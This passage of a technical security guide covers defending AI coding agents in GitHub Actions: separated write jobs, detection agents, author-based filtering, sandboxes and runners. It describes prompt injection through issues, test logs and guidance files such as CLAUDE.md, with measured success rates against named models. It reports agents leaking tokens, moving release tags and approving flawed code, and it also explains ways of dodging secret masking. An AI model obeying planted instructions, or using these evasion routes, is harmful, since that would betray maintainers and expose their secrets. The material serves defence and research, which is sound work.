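The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. To request a label, it calls a tool on a server in a separate container, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The server offers tools only for the operations that the workflow enables, plus a few for reporting problems. It checks each call against a schema and adds valid requests to a file.

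The agent then receives a success message, but GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the message confirms only that the server recorded the request. Nothing changes on GitHub until the agent has finished.

When the agent exits, its job uploads the file as an artifact. The specification doesn't allow the jobs to pass requests through environment variables, network connections or shared file systems, because artifacts give better access control and leave a record for later investigation.

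A detection job with no write permission then examines the requests and any code changes. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this job runs a second AI agent that looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. GitHub's *Threat Detection*, as it stood in April 2026, says the job uses the same AI engine as the main workflow by default. It returns its reasons and a yes-or-no answer for each of three problems (prompt injection, a leaked secret or a malicious patch). One "yes" blocks all the writes, as does a failure of the detection job.

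The detection agent may share the first agent's weaknesses, since it uses the same engine and reads output that an attacker may have influenced. GitHub's description gives no figures for how many attacks the stage catches or how many harmless requests it blocks. Maintainers can add conventional tools, such as a secret scanner, that don't follow instructions in the text they check. They can also switch off the AI analysis or the whole stage.

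If the detection job approves, the write stage processes the requests in a fixed order. It checks the schema again, enforces the count limits and cleans the text. If the maintainers have set a list of permitted domains, it replaces links to other domains with a notice. It then checks that the workflow may write to the target repository and resolves references between requests, such as a comment on an issue that another request will create. It calls GitHub only after completing these steps.

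The default limits are low for most operations:

| Operation | Default limit per run |
|---|---|
| Create an issue | 1 |
| Post a comment | 1, with up to 50 links |
| Add labels | 5 calls with up to 10 labels each |
| Close an issue | 1 |
| Create a pull request | 1 |
| Close a pull request | 10 |

If the agent exceeds the limit for a type of request, the specification requires the write stage to reject every request of that type, not just the extra ones. This prevents an attacker from getting part of a flood of requests through. But one hostile issue in a scheduled batch could make the agent exceed its limit, and then none of the other issues would get a label.

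By default, operations such as commenting apply only to the issue or pull request that started the run. Maintainers can instead specify a fixed issue or pull request number, or set `target: "*"` to let the agent choose. The wildcard has the same weakness as Google's example unless other rules narrow the choice, such as a rule that restricts changes to issues whose titles start with "[bot]".

Maintainers can also block labels by pattern, and blocked patterns override the allowed list. GitHub recommends blocking patterns for repositories with too many labels to list, and gives the example of labels that start with `~`, which projects often use to trigger workflows. An allowed list is safer where it is practical, because it also excludes labels added later.

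Some operations on GitHub's list can undermine other controls. One approves workflow runs that are waiting for a maintainer's approval, so an agent with that operation could approve an attacker's run from a fork. Another merges pull requests after policy checks, though GitHub labels it experimental. An agent that reads text from strangers should have neither operation.

### Harm within the permitted operations

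Structural checks don't show whether a permitted action is right. If the agent labels a vulnerability report as a question, the report may wait longer for attention. A wrong label can have a larger effect if other software acts on labels, for instance by closing issues marked as duplicates. GitHub also notes that an agent with no secrets can still fill a repository with pointless issues or post objectionable links, which is why safe outputs limits both the number of writes and their content.

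A false comment can be worse because it appears under the name of the project's bot. An attacker might get the agent to tell users that a malicious package is the official fix. Removing links doesn't prevent this if the comment names the package in plain text. GitHub adds a footer by default saying that AI generated the comment, but readers may still assume the project endorses it.

The comment can also mislead another agent. Some projects let an agent read comments only from trusted accounts, but if those accounts include the project's own bot, an outsider's instructions can reach the agent through the bot's comment. Instructions can also reach later runs through memory that an agent keeps between runs. GitHub's specification addresses this by storing memory separately for each trust level, so that a run on untrusted content can't write notes that a more trusted run will read.

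An agent's output can pass every structural check and still leak private data. In the GitLost attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent posted one permitted comment on the issue that had started the run, but the comment contained text from a private repository. Credentials can also get through. GitHub rates its pattern search for them as only moderately effective because new formats can evade it.

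InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the researchers recommend limiting what agents can disclose in public, especially when they respond to issues. By October, GitHub's specification also covered this risk. Private workflows now restrict writing to public places by default, and a strict compiler setting rejects attempts to turn this off. But Levi's team attacked a workflow in a public repository, where removing the agent's access to private repositories is a more direct fix.

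A narrow request format limits how much an attacker can extract through the write job. The labeller can leave a new issue with one of seven combinations of labels, including none, or fail visibly. With eight possible outcomes, each issue can leak at most three bits, so extracting a 256-bit key this way would take at least 86 issues.

The job log can reveal far more, because anyone signed in to GitHub can read it on a public repository, and GitHub prints a step's environment variables there. In the example, those variables include the model's complete reply, even if the script rejects it. GitHub hides stored secrets that appear in their original form, but an agent can get around this by, for instance, adding a space between characters. The write job's checks therefore can't protect a secret that the agent can read.

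### What the separation costs

The main drawback of a hand-written workflow is the extra code to maintain. The labeller's list of labels appears in both the prompt and the script, so adding a label means changing both. If a maintainer updates only the prompt, the write job rejects the new label and the run fails. Safe outputs needs much less code, but the project has to adopt GitHub's Markdown format and compiler, and review the generated workflow file.

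Runs also take longer, because the write job can't start until the analysis job has finished and each job has to wait for a runner. Safe outputs adds the detection job between them, which makes another call to a model. GitHub warns that this job can time out on large patches and sometimes blocks harmless output. A delay of a minute or two hardly matters for labelling, but contributors will notice it when they expect an agent to answer their comments.

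Pull requests that an agent creates this way don't start the project's CI by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. Maintainers have to configure a trigger or start the tests themselves before they can judge the change.

The design works poorly for tasks where the agent must see the result of one write before deciding on the next. For example, an agent can't push a fix, wait for the tests and revise the fix in the same run, because nothing reaches GitHub until the agent exits. Safe outputs lets one request depend on the success of another, but the agent has to plan both in advance. If a later request fails, GitHub doesn't undo the earlier ones.

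Maintainers can add custom jobs for operations that GitHub's list doesn't include, such as updating an internal bug tracker. These jobs receive the agent's output and may hold their own credentials. As InfoQ notes, the built-in protections don't cover custom jobs, so maintainers must write their own checks on values, counts and targets. A custom job that accepts a command or an arbitrary web address from the agent would give an attacker most of the access that the separation was meant to remove.

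## How can a contributor's text and files be kept from acting as instructions?

Maintainers can largely stop an agent from loading a contributor's files as project guidance, but no one can reliably stop a model from following instructions in text it has to read. Maintainers can only control how much text reaches the agent, whose text it is and what form it arrives in. Files deserve more attention than they usually get, because many models that refuse an instruction in a pull request description follow the same instruction in a file such as CLAUDE.md.

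### Pasting an issue or passing its number

The two-job issue labeller pastes the issue's title and body into the prompt. A workflow can instead give the agent only the issue number:

```yaml
prompt: |
  Choose up to two labels for issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
  Use the issue-reading tool to fetch its text.
```

If the prompt identifies an issue only by its number, an outsider can't change the prompt, because GitHub assigns the number. The agent then fetches the issue's text with a tool call, and developers train models to give tool results less authority than a user's request. Fetching the text separately also lets other software filter it before the model reads it.

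An agent given the issue number instead of the text still reads everything the outsider wrote, and GitHub acknowledges that data returned by its read-only tool can manipulate a model. The agent also needs a tool and permission to read issues, and the run takes at least one more call to the model. The tool may also return later edits to the issue, or comments that the maintainers didn't intend to include. For a labeller with no tools and a strict write job, pasting the text from the event record is simpler and exposes less. Passing the number suits agents that need tools anyway, for instance to search the code for the cause of a bug.

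An outsider's text can also reach the agent through test logs. Isbarov and colleagues tested this on a workflow that gave Claude the logs of failed tests and asked it to fix the code. They added a test whose error message contained instructions that looked like deployment steps. When they ran it from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit in all five runs. The attack failed from an outside fork only because the workflow's condition happened to depend on the event record's pull request list, which GitHub leaves empty for forks.

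### Why a warning in the prompt is not a boundary

Many prompts include a warning to treat the issue as data and ignore any instructions in it. This may make attacks less likely to succeed, but nothing outside the model enforces it, whereas GitHub's servers reject a write made with a read-only token no matter why the agent attempted it. The warning works only if the model recognises the hostile instruction and doesn't follow it, and the attacker writes the text that the model is judging. On a public repository, the attacker can also read the warning and test attacks on a copy of the workflow.

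Instructions that resemble ordinary work are hard to recognise. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' tests, an issue written as a routine diagnostic request led Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories. In another, a fake internal audit notice in a pull request description led reviewers built on some OpenAI and Google models to approve a flawed change.

Even a low success rate is a problem, because an attacker can keep opening issues for free until one works.

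Some defences mark untrusted text with special formatting to distinguish it from the maintainers' request. The model can still follow instructions in the marked text, so the formatting isn't a security boundary either.

### Cleaning the text before the agent reads it

GitHub Agentic Workflows can supply a sanitised copy of the text that triggered a run. The sanitiser disables @mentions, makes XML and HTML tags harmless, and removes control characters and all links except HTTPS links to trusted domains. It limits the text to half a megabyte and 65,000 lines. Maintainers insert the copy with an expression such as `steps.sanitized.outputs.body`. GitHub's *Templating* describes this and the other expressions a prompt may contain.

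The compiler rejects prompts that refer to secrets or environment variables, so a maintainer can't accidentally send a key to the model. However, GitHub's list of permitted expressions includes event properties in general, so the compiler may not reject a raw issue title, which GitHub tells maintainers not to use.

Sanitising removes hidden characters and markup that could confuse other software, but it leaves plainly worded instructions intact. Filters that look for suspicious wording are meant to catch these. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes such filtering as "a cat-and-mouse game". Attackers can rephrase an instruction, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless text, and maintainers who tighten the filter in response block more legitimate reports.

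### Filtering by author

GitHub's alternative, integrity filtering, ignores the wording and considers who wrote the text and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. When the agent uses a tool to fetch issues or comments, a gateway checks each item and removes those below a minimum level before the model sees them. GitHub defines four levels that maintainers can choose as the minimum:

| Level | What qualifies |
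|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, by any author |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, pull requests from the project's own branches, and trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | Content from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything else, including content from people with no association |

Each level also admits everything above it. This configuration sets the minimum and adds some exceptions:

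```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["my-org/my-project"]
    min-integrity: approved
    approval-labels: [agent-approved]
    blocked-users: [known-spammer]
```

Public repositories use `approved` if the maintainers don't set a level. The older lockdown mode stayed off with the default GITHUB_TOKEN, so the `approved` default protects many more projects. It also hides most bug reports from a triage agent. GitHub suggests `unapproved` for community triage, but that still excludes people with no association, including many first-time bug reporters. Maintainers who want all issues sorted have to choose `none`, which removes only content from blocked users. GitHub recommends that level only if someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied.

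The filter is more useful for agents that review code or update documentation, because maintainers can let individual items through. An approval label raises an issue to `approved`, and an optional feature lets maintainers do the same with a thumbs-up. But the rule checks only whether the label is present, so the issue stays `approved` even if its author later edits the text. Similarly, a merged pull request qualifies for the highest level, although its author can still edit the description.

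The filter is only as reliable as the author association label it uses. For example, content from a hijacked maintainer's account still counts as `approved`. The filter acts on the results of tool calls, so maintainers shouldn't expect the minimum level to block issue text that a workflow pastes into the prompt.

Integrity filtering implements part of an established security model called decentralised information flow control. Every item *x* and agent *a* has a set of integrity tags *I*, which record how far to trust it, and a set of secrecy tags *S*, which record the private sources it may contain. The model has two rules:

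- The agent may read *x* if *S*(*x*) ⊆ *S*(*a*) and *I*(*a*) ⊆ *I*(*x*).
- The agent may write to *x* if *S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*x*) and *I*(*x*) ⊆ *I*(*a*).

If an agent may read a private repository, *S*(*a*) contains that repository's tag. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so the second rule would stop the agent from posting there. This would have prevented the GitLost leak, but GitHub Next says Agentic Workflows so far tracks secrecy tags without enforcing the rules on them. Until it does, maintainers need `allowed-repos` to limit which repositories the agent can read.

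### How a contributor's file becomes project guidance

Coding agents look for files that describe a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted memory, and OpenAI's Codex searches the directory tree for AGENTS.md. Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

In a configuration-file injection, the contributor adds or edits one of these files in a pull request. If the workflow checks out the contributor's version of the repository, the agent finds the file where the project's own guidance would normally be, and the model has no way to distinguish the contributor's text from the project's.

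The plain `pull_request` trigger doesn't keep a contributor's files from acting as instructions, because the workflow by default checks out a merge commit that includes them. The trigger's read-only token and lack of secrets don't stop instructions in those files from influencing the review itself.

Coding assistants on developers' own machines have a similar weakness. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a study that put 314 attacks into rule files for GitHub Copilot and Cursor and reached an 84% success rate in running malicious commands. There, the developer is present and has chosen to use the rule file, but in CI nobody is watching and the file arrives with the change that the agent is supposed to check.

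### GitInject's results by model

For each run, GitInject, a framework by Isbarov and colleagues, creates a new GitHub repository, installs a real agent workflow and submits the attack as an outsider would. It then uses GitHub's API to check for effects such as a token in a public comment, and deletes the repository. When the attack aimed to make a reviewer miss a flaw, another model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

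They ran each attack five times. The table gives the number of attacks that worked on each model:

| Model | Attacks in issue or pull request text | Attacks in guidance files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
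| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every injection in issue or pull request text, but four of those six followed both guidance files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the files. These figures exclude the attack that runs up the project's model bill. That attack needs no injected command and also worked on models that refused everything else.

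In the clearest comparison, Isbarov and colleagues gave the Gemini agent an identically worded instruction to find and reveal Google's API key in two different places. The instruction failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the pull request description, but succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. The difference therefore came from where the agent found the instruction.

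The attacks also didn't depend on exact wording. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and ran each paraphrase once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in CLAUDE.md but failed in the pull request description.

Two file attacks per model are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. Even if an attack failed in all five runs, its true success rate could be as high as 43.4% per run, by the researchers' calculation. The study also doesn't cover the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released since. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study did better than older ones, but the newest Gemini model followed the instructions in both files, so upgrading the model is not a dependable fix.

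### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues also ran two Claude Code attacks on GitLab's CI system and on an agent that handles pull requests on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table shows successful runs out of five:

| Attack | Where the instruction was | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw from the reviewer | CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
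| Hide a flaw from the reviewer | Pull request description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reveal a token | CLAUDE.md | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reveal a token | Pull request description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The file attacks carried over to other platforms because they need only a checkout step that puts the contributor's file where the agent looks for guidance. On Hugging Face, the description was dangerous too. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives the description the same authority as a guidance file, but they didn't examine its internals. A project that moves an agent to another platform therefore needs to repeat its tests.

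### Taking guidance only from the base branch

The base branch is the branch that a pull request asks to change. Only people with write access can edit it, so it is the right source for an agent's guidance. Under `pull_request`, the workflow has to request it explicitly:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}
    persist-credentials: false
```

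The job can then give the agent the proposed change as a diff. If the contributor has edited CLAUDE.md, the agent sees the edit as part of the diff and doesn't load it as guidance. It may still follow instructions in the edit, but in GitInject's tests models resisted instructions in pull request text much more often than instructions in guidance files. However, the agent can't easily explore or test the code with the change applied.

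Some actions make a similar substitution themselves. Claude Code Action now replaces `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` directory with the base branch's versions before it starts the agent. Before version 1.0.74, it read `.mcp.json` from the contributor's version and enabled every tool server listed there. A contributor could use this to run any program on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets, according to OSV's *CVE 2026 47751*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. The attacker didn't have to persuade the model of anything, because Claude Code acts on such settings before it applies any limits on the agent's tools.

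By April 2026, the action's list of files to replace had grown to include CLAUDE.md, but mahangu (2026) pointed out in *fix*, a proposed change to the action, that it covered only the file in the repository's top directory. A project that relies on this protection should check what its installed version replaces, for instance by opening a test pull request with a harmless instruction in a nested CLAUDE.md file.

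### Removing the files or blocking changes to them

A job that needs the contributor's full version can delete the guidance files after checkout and before the agent starts. Isbarov and colleagues tested removing every Markdown file, which also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation. Deleting only the known guidance files avoids that problem, but the agent still loses the project's real guidance unless the job restores it from the base branch.

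Any list of files will go out of date. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test attacks through these files, but a filter that covers only Markdown would miss them. Vendors can make their agents load more files with any release, so a project that uses a list has to review it whenever it upgrades the agent.

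Another option is to refuse automatic review of any pull request that changes a guidance file. GitHub's `paths-ignore` filter can't enforce this because it skips a workflow only if every changed file matches. An attacker can get past it by editing CLAUDE.md and one source file. The job needs a script that lists the changed files and stops the job if any of them is a guidance file. GitHub's API lists at most 3,000 files per pull request, so the script should also stop the job if the list reaches that limit.

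Blocking these changes means a maintainer has to review honest improvements to the guidance without the agent's help. This adds little work for most projects, because guidance files rarely change and a person should read such edits anyway. But if a maintainer merges a harmful edit, every later run loads it from the base branch as trusted guidance.

### Restricting the agent's tools

If a hostile instruction gets through, the agent can follow it only with the tools it has. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers list the permitted tools and shell commands:

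```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed: [issue_read]
  bash: ["echo", "git status"]
```

GitHub warns against using a wildcard here, which would allow any command. Claude Code Action and run-gemini-cli have similar lists.

In GitInject's tests, removing shell access stopped the attacks that stole credentials through shell commands, including those in guidance files. Read-only commands can also be dangerous. One attack used a text search to find a token that the checkout action had stored on the runner, so Isbarov and colleagues advise also removing commands that search or print files. They don't claim that this closes every route to a credential, since an agent's built-in file reader, for instance, may be able to open files outside the repository.

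Limiting an agent's tools doesn't prevent attacks on its judgment. If an instruction in CLAUDE.md makes a review agent ignore a flaw, the agent hasn't used any forbidden tool, and its comment looks like any other approval. Isbarov and colleagues found no simple workflow setting that prevents this once the file has loaded, so a person still has to review the changes the agent approves.

Whether an agent can work without a shell depends on its task. A labeller doesn't need one, and many reviews need only the diff and the surrounding code. An agent that needs test results can work without a shell if it gets them from a separate job, but an agent that has to reproduce a bug needs a shell.

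### What the checkout action refuses

Version 7 of GitHub's checkout action blocks some of the ways in which a contributor's files reach a privileged job. It compares the requested repository and commit with those of the fork's pull request and stops if they match. The table combines the rules and exceptions that GitHub describes:

| What the job tries to fetch | Does checkout refuse? |
|---|---|
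| A fork's pull request code under `pull_request_target` | Yes |
| The same code under `workflow_run`, if a pull request event started the first workflow | Yes |
| The same code under `issue_comment` | No |
| The merge commit under plain `pull_request` | No |
| Code from an unrelated repository | No |
| Fork code that the job gets with Git commands or from an artifact | No |

The refusal applies only to forks, so the action still fetches pull requests from the project's own branches. Projects that pin the action to an exact version or commit have to upgrade to get the protection. According to TechRepublic, version 1 won't receive it.

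The refusal blocks some configuration-file injection, because an agent can't load a file that never reaches the runner. But an agent that runs under `pull_request`, or that a maintainer starts with a comment, can still get the contributor's files.

A maintainer who needs the files under `pull_request_target` can override the refusal:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7
  with:
    ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
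    path: contribution
    persist-credentials: false
    allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true
```

GitHub's condition for doing this is that nothing executes the fetched code, which is too weak for an agent that may load the files as guidance. The `path` line helps by putting the files in a subdirectory. Without it, checkout writes them to the job's normal working directory, where an agent usually looks for guidance first. Some agents load guidance from subdirectories too, so the job should still delete any guidance files from `contribution` before the agent starts.

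## What do disposable, isolated runners add?

A disposable runner prevents a hostile run from leaving anything behind for the next run. It doesn't protect what the job can reach while it runs, so a project also needs a boundary inside the machine between the agent and the job's credentials. Both matter most when the agent has a shell, because a contributor who hijacks the agent can then run programs on the runner.

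### What each boundary hides

A fresh virtual machine separates a job from other jobs. A container inside that machine separates the agent from the rest of the job by giving it a limited set of files and its own list of processes. A process sandbox restricts the commands that the agent starts, but not the agent's main program.

| | Fresh virtual machine | Container for the agent | Sandbox around the agent's commands |
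|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Hides other jobs' files but none of this job's | Shows only the container image and the directories the workflow adds | Often leaves most of the disk readable |
| Environment variables | Hides other jobs' variables | Shows only those the workflow passes in | Can remove chosen variables |
| Other processes | Shows all of this job's | Hides those outside the container | Depends on the settings |
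| Docker service | Usually available | Hidden unless the workflow adds its socket | Depends on the settings |

Docker usually runs the containers on Linux runners, and programs control it through a file called a socket. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that a job with access to the socket can inspect other containers and run commands in them. An agent that can reach the socket can therefore escape its own container.

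The `container` key in a workflow file is a poor boundary for this reason. It puts all the job's ordinary steps in one container, and on Linux the runner adds the Docker socket to it. A step can instead start a separate container for the agent:

```yaml
- run: |
    mkdir -p output
    docker run --rm --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
      --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" \
      --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
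      -v "$PWD/input:/input:ro" \
      -v "$PWD/output:/output" \
      example/agent
```

Here the agent can read the `input` directory, where an earlier step saved the proposed change, and write its answer to `output`. It can't access the repository's Git configuration, the runner's environment variables or processes outside the container. It still has internet access, and it needs a way to call the model, ideally through a proxy that keeps the API key outside the container.

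### What a GitHub-hosted runner provides

GitHub creates a new virtual machine for each job and discards it when the job ends. According to GitHub's *Secure use*, this leaves "no way to persistently compromise this environment". Standard hosted runners are free and unlimited for public repositories.

A job has almost complete control of the runner it runs on. GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* explains that programs on Linux and macOS runners can get administrator rights without a password, and those on Windows already have them. A hijacked agent with an unrestricted shell can use those rights to search the whole machine.

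GitHub's single-CPU runners, labelled `ubuntu-slim`, are an exception to the one-machine rule because each job gets a new container on a shared virtual machine. The container is unprivileged and can't start Docker containers, so the example above wouldn't work on it. GitHub recommends these runners for light tasks such as issue operations and stops their jobs after 15 minutes. They could suit a write job that only applies labels, if the smaller image includes the tools the job's script needs.

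A new machine is also only as clean as the image GitHub builds it from. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a misconfigured self-hosted runner at GitHub that gave access to internal infrastructure and secrets. Khan thought it very likely that an attacker could have used this access to add malicious code to the images used for all of GitHub's hosted runners. GitHub paid a $20,000 bounty for the report.

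### Why persistent self-hosted runners are the worst case

Some projects run jobs on their own machines because they need unusual hardware or access to an internal system. By default, a self-hosted runner keeps files and background processes from one job when it starts the next. A hostile job can leave a program running that waits for a more privileged job and steals its credentials. If an organisation shares the runner among several repositories, the privileged job may belong to a different project.

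The machine's location adds a second danger. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* points out that self-hosted runners usually have access to internal networks and may store credentials. On a cloud machine, a job may also be able to query the provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials for the machine's cloud account. A hostile job can use this access without waiting for another job.

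An agent makes such a machine easier to attack. GitHub's warnings about self-hosted runners mostly cover malicious code in pull requests, but if the workflow gives its triage agent a shell, an outsider may only need to open an issue to attack the machine. GitHub's approval setting for forks doesn't hold runs triggered by issues.

### The PyTorch runner attack

In August 2023, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan broke into the self-hosted runners of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and reported the flaw to Meta. Stawinski published the details in January 2024.

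The researchers got a typo correction merged, which exempted their later pull requests from approval. They then opened a draft pull request, which wouldn't notify the maintainers. Its workflow ran their script on three self-hosted machines.

The script installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program and connected it to an organisation the researchers controlled. They chose this program because the machines already ran it, so security software and firewalls were unlikely to block it. The second copy kept running after the pull request's job ended and gave the researchers remote control with administrator rights.

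A run from a fork normally gets a read-only token, so the researchers waited for one of PyTorch's own workflows to use the same machine. The checkout action stored that workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN on disk, and the token had write access to the repository. They used it to change the title of a release as proof of access and to delete the logs of their own runs.

The researchers also obtained secrets that had never been on the self-hosted machines. A weekly workflow used two personal access tokens but ran only on GitHub-hosted runners. The researchers used a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN to create a branch, alter a script that the workflow used, and start the workflow on that branch. The personal tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories. A similar attack yielded Amazon cloud keys with permission to upload PyTorch releases.

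A disposable runner would have stopped this attack, because the researchers' program would have disappeared when the first job ended, before the machine could run a trusted workflow. The weekly workflow did use a disposable hosted runner, but that didn't help once the researchers could change the code that ran there.

PyTorch's setup was not unusual, since a self-hosted runner is persistent if the owner follows the default installation steps, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. Willison (2024), in *14th January 2024*, reported that the researchers recommended requiring approval for every outside collaborator. They also advised using hosted runners for fork pull requests, or isolated single-use runners if a project had to provide its own.

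### GitHub's current advice

GitHub's *Secure use* says that public repositories should "almost never" use self-hosted runners, and its *Managing access to self-hosted runners using groups* recommends them only for private repositories. Private repositories need some caution too, because anyone who can read and fork one may be able to run code on the runner.

Organisations can group their runners and restrict which repositories may use each group. This limits how many projects share a compromised machine, but projects in the same group can still affect each other.

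Few agents need a self-hosted machine. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the job that calls it doesn't need a GPU. A project that needs special hardware for its tests can keep those tests on its own machines and move the agent's analysis job to a hosted runner. Hardware tests that run outsiders' code are still risky, so they need approval or single-use machines.

### Single-use self-hosted runners

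A single-use, or ephemeral, runner accepts one job and then leaves GitHub's list of available runners. An administrator requests this when registering the machine:

```
./config.sh --url https://github.com/example-org \
  --token "$REGISTRATION_TOKEN" --ephemeral
```

A just-in-time runner works similarly, but a separate program gets a configuration from GitHub's API and passes it to the runner at startup. That program can run on another machine, which keeps the credential for creating runners away from the agent.

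Neither method cleans the machine. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* explains that GitHub removes the runner's registration after one job, but the owner has to write the automation that wipes the machine. If the owner starts another just-in-time runner on the same hardware without wiping it, files or processes from the previous job may still be there.

The reverse mistake is to destroy an ordinary runner after each job without registering it as single-use. GitHub may send such a runner another job while it is shutting down. The two jobs could then overlap, and one could read secrets that the other passed as command-line arguments.

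Running this system takes continuing work:

- **Scaling:** GitHub recommends its Actions Runner Controller for automatically creating and removing runners, but only for teams that know Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Its alternative, the Scale Set Client, leaves the creation and removal of machines to the owner.
- **Updates:** a team that turns off automatic updates has 30 days to install each new version of the runner software, after which GitHub stops sending jobs. If a critical security update comes out, GitHub stops sending jobs until the team installs it.
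- **Credentials:** the scaling system needs permission to register and delete runners. For an organisation, a personal token needs the broad `admin:org` scope, while a GitHub App can use a permission that covers only self-hosted runners.
- **Speed:** each job has to wait for a clean machine and may have to download its tools again. If no suitable runner appears within 24 hours, the job fails.

Making a runner single-use does not change what it can reach on the network. If it can reach an internal database or a metadata service, one hostile job is enough to exploit that access. The owner therefore also has to put single-use runners on a separate network.

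### The container layout in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows puts boundaries inside the virtual machine, where an ordinary GitHub Actions job has none by default. Its main containers have different jobs:

| Container | What it does | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the coding agent and its commands | The task and a restricted view of the machine's files |
| Firewall | Controls the agent's network traffic | The list of permitted destinations |
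| Tool gateway | Starts tool servers and passes requests to them | Tool credentials and access to the Docker socket |
| Credential proxy | Forwards requests to the model | The model key, for supported agents |

The gateway needs the Docker socket because it starts each tool server in its own container. The agent reaches the gateway over the network, so it doesn't need the socket.

GitHub's March 2026 design lets the agent use the software already on the runner by giving it a read-only view of the host's files, with some paths hidden. The agent runs in a "chroot jail", which makes that view look like the whole file system.

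GitHub's documentation describes a looser version of this mode, with only some system directories mounted read-only. The agent can read and write the host's home directory and `/tmp`. Home directories can contain credentials from earlier logins, so maintainers should avoid logging in to other services before the agent starts and should check what the agent can read in their version.

The layout depends on the Linux kernel, the container software, the firewall and the gateway. A serious flaw in any of these could let an agent out of its container, though the virtual machine would still separate it from other jobs. GitHub also doesn't try to prevent attacks that use side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

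### Credentials that a process sandbox leaves readable

GitInject shows that a sandbox can hide one copy of a credential and leave another readable. Isbarov and colleagues tested workflows where the bubblewrap sandbox removed the GITHUB_TOKEN variable from the environment of the agent's commands. An injected instruction to print the variable failed, and network restrictions blocked an attempt to send data to an outside server. But Codex's sandbox let commands read the Git configuration, where the checkout action had left another copy of the token.

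Gemini CLI removed Google's API key from the environment of the commands it started but kept the key in its own environment. Linux can let a process read the environment of another process that belongs to the same user, so a command could recover the key from the Gemini CLI process. The GEMINI.md attack obtained the key this way.

Putting Gemini CLI and its commands in one container wouldn't have closed this gap, because the key would be in the container with them. A sandbox that gave the commands a separate process list would have hidden the parent process from them, and a credential proxy would have kept the key out of the agent's process.

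Maintainers can test their setup by placing harmless marker values where the job keeps its credentials, then running commands inside the sandbox to look for them. The test takes little time and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It covers only the places the maintainers think of, so they should still remove unnecessary credentials first.

### Damage that outlasts the machine

An attacker often needs only one run. Isbarov and colleagues tried 23 combinations of attack and target on GitHub Actions and confirmed that 15 worked. They didn't test self-hosted runners, so all 15 attacks succeeded on machines that GitHub discards after each job. They also didn't compare agents with and without an added container, so the study doesn't show how many attacks a container would stop.

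Deleting the runner doesn't reverse what the job has done elsewhere. A stolen model key keeps working until someone revokes it, and a comment or a moved release tag stays on GitHub. The build cache and the job's artifacts also remain, so a poisoned file can reach a release job on a clean machine. Maintainers therefore have to control what later jobs accept, even if no two jobs share a runner.

Disposing of a runner can also destroy evidence, so GitHub recommends sending the logs of single-use runners to external storage before the machines disappear. Agentic Workflows records network activity at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway. It also monitors sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. A project should keep a copy of such logs where the job's token can't delete them, because the PyTorch researchers used a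 stolen token to delete the logs of their own activity.

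## What can filtering outbound network traffic stop?

Egress filtering can stop a hijacked agent from sending a stolen credential straight to an attacker's server, even if the agent has a shell. But the agent can still send the credential through a service the job has to reach, and every GitHub Actions job has to reach GitHub. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak credentials this way.

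GitHub-hosted runners don't restrict outbound traffic by default. The September 2026 campaign that hid shell commands in issues relied on this to send data to the attacker's server. An allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations, would have stopped that transfer unless the server was on the list. On a self-hosted runner, an allowlist can also block access to the internal network and the cloud provider's metadata service.

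### How a filter recognises a destination

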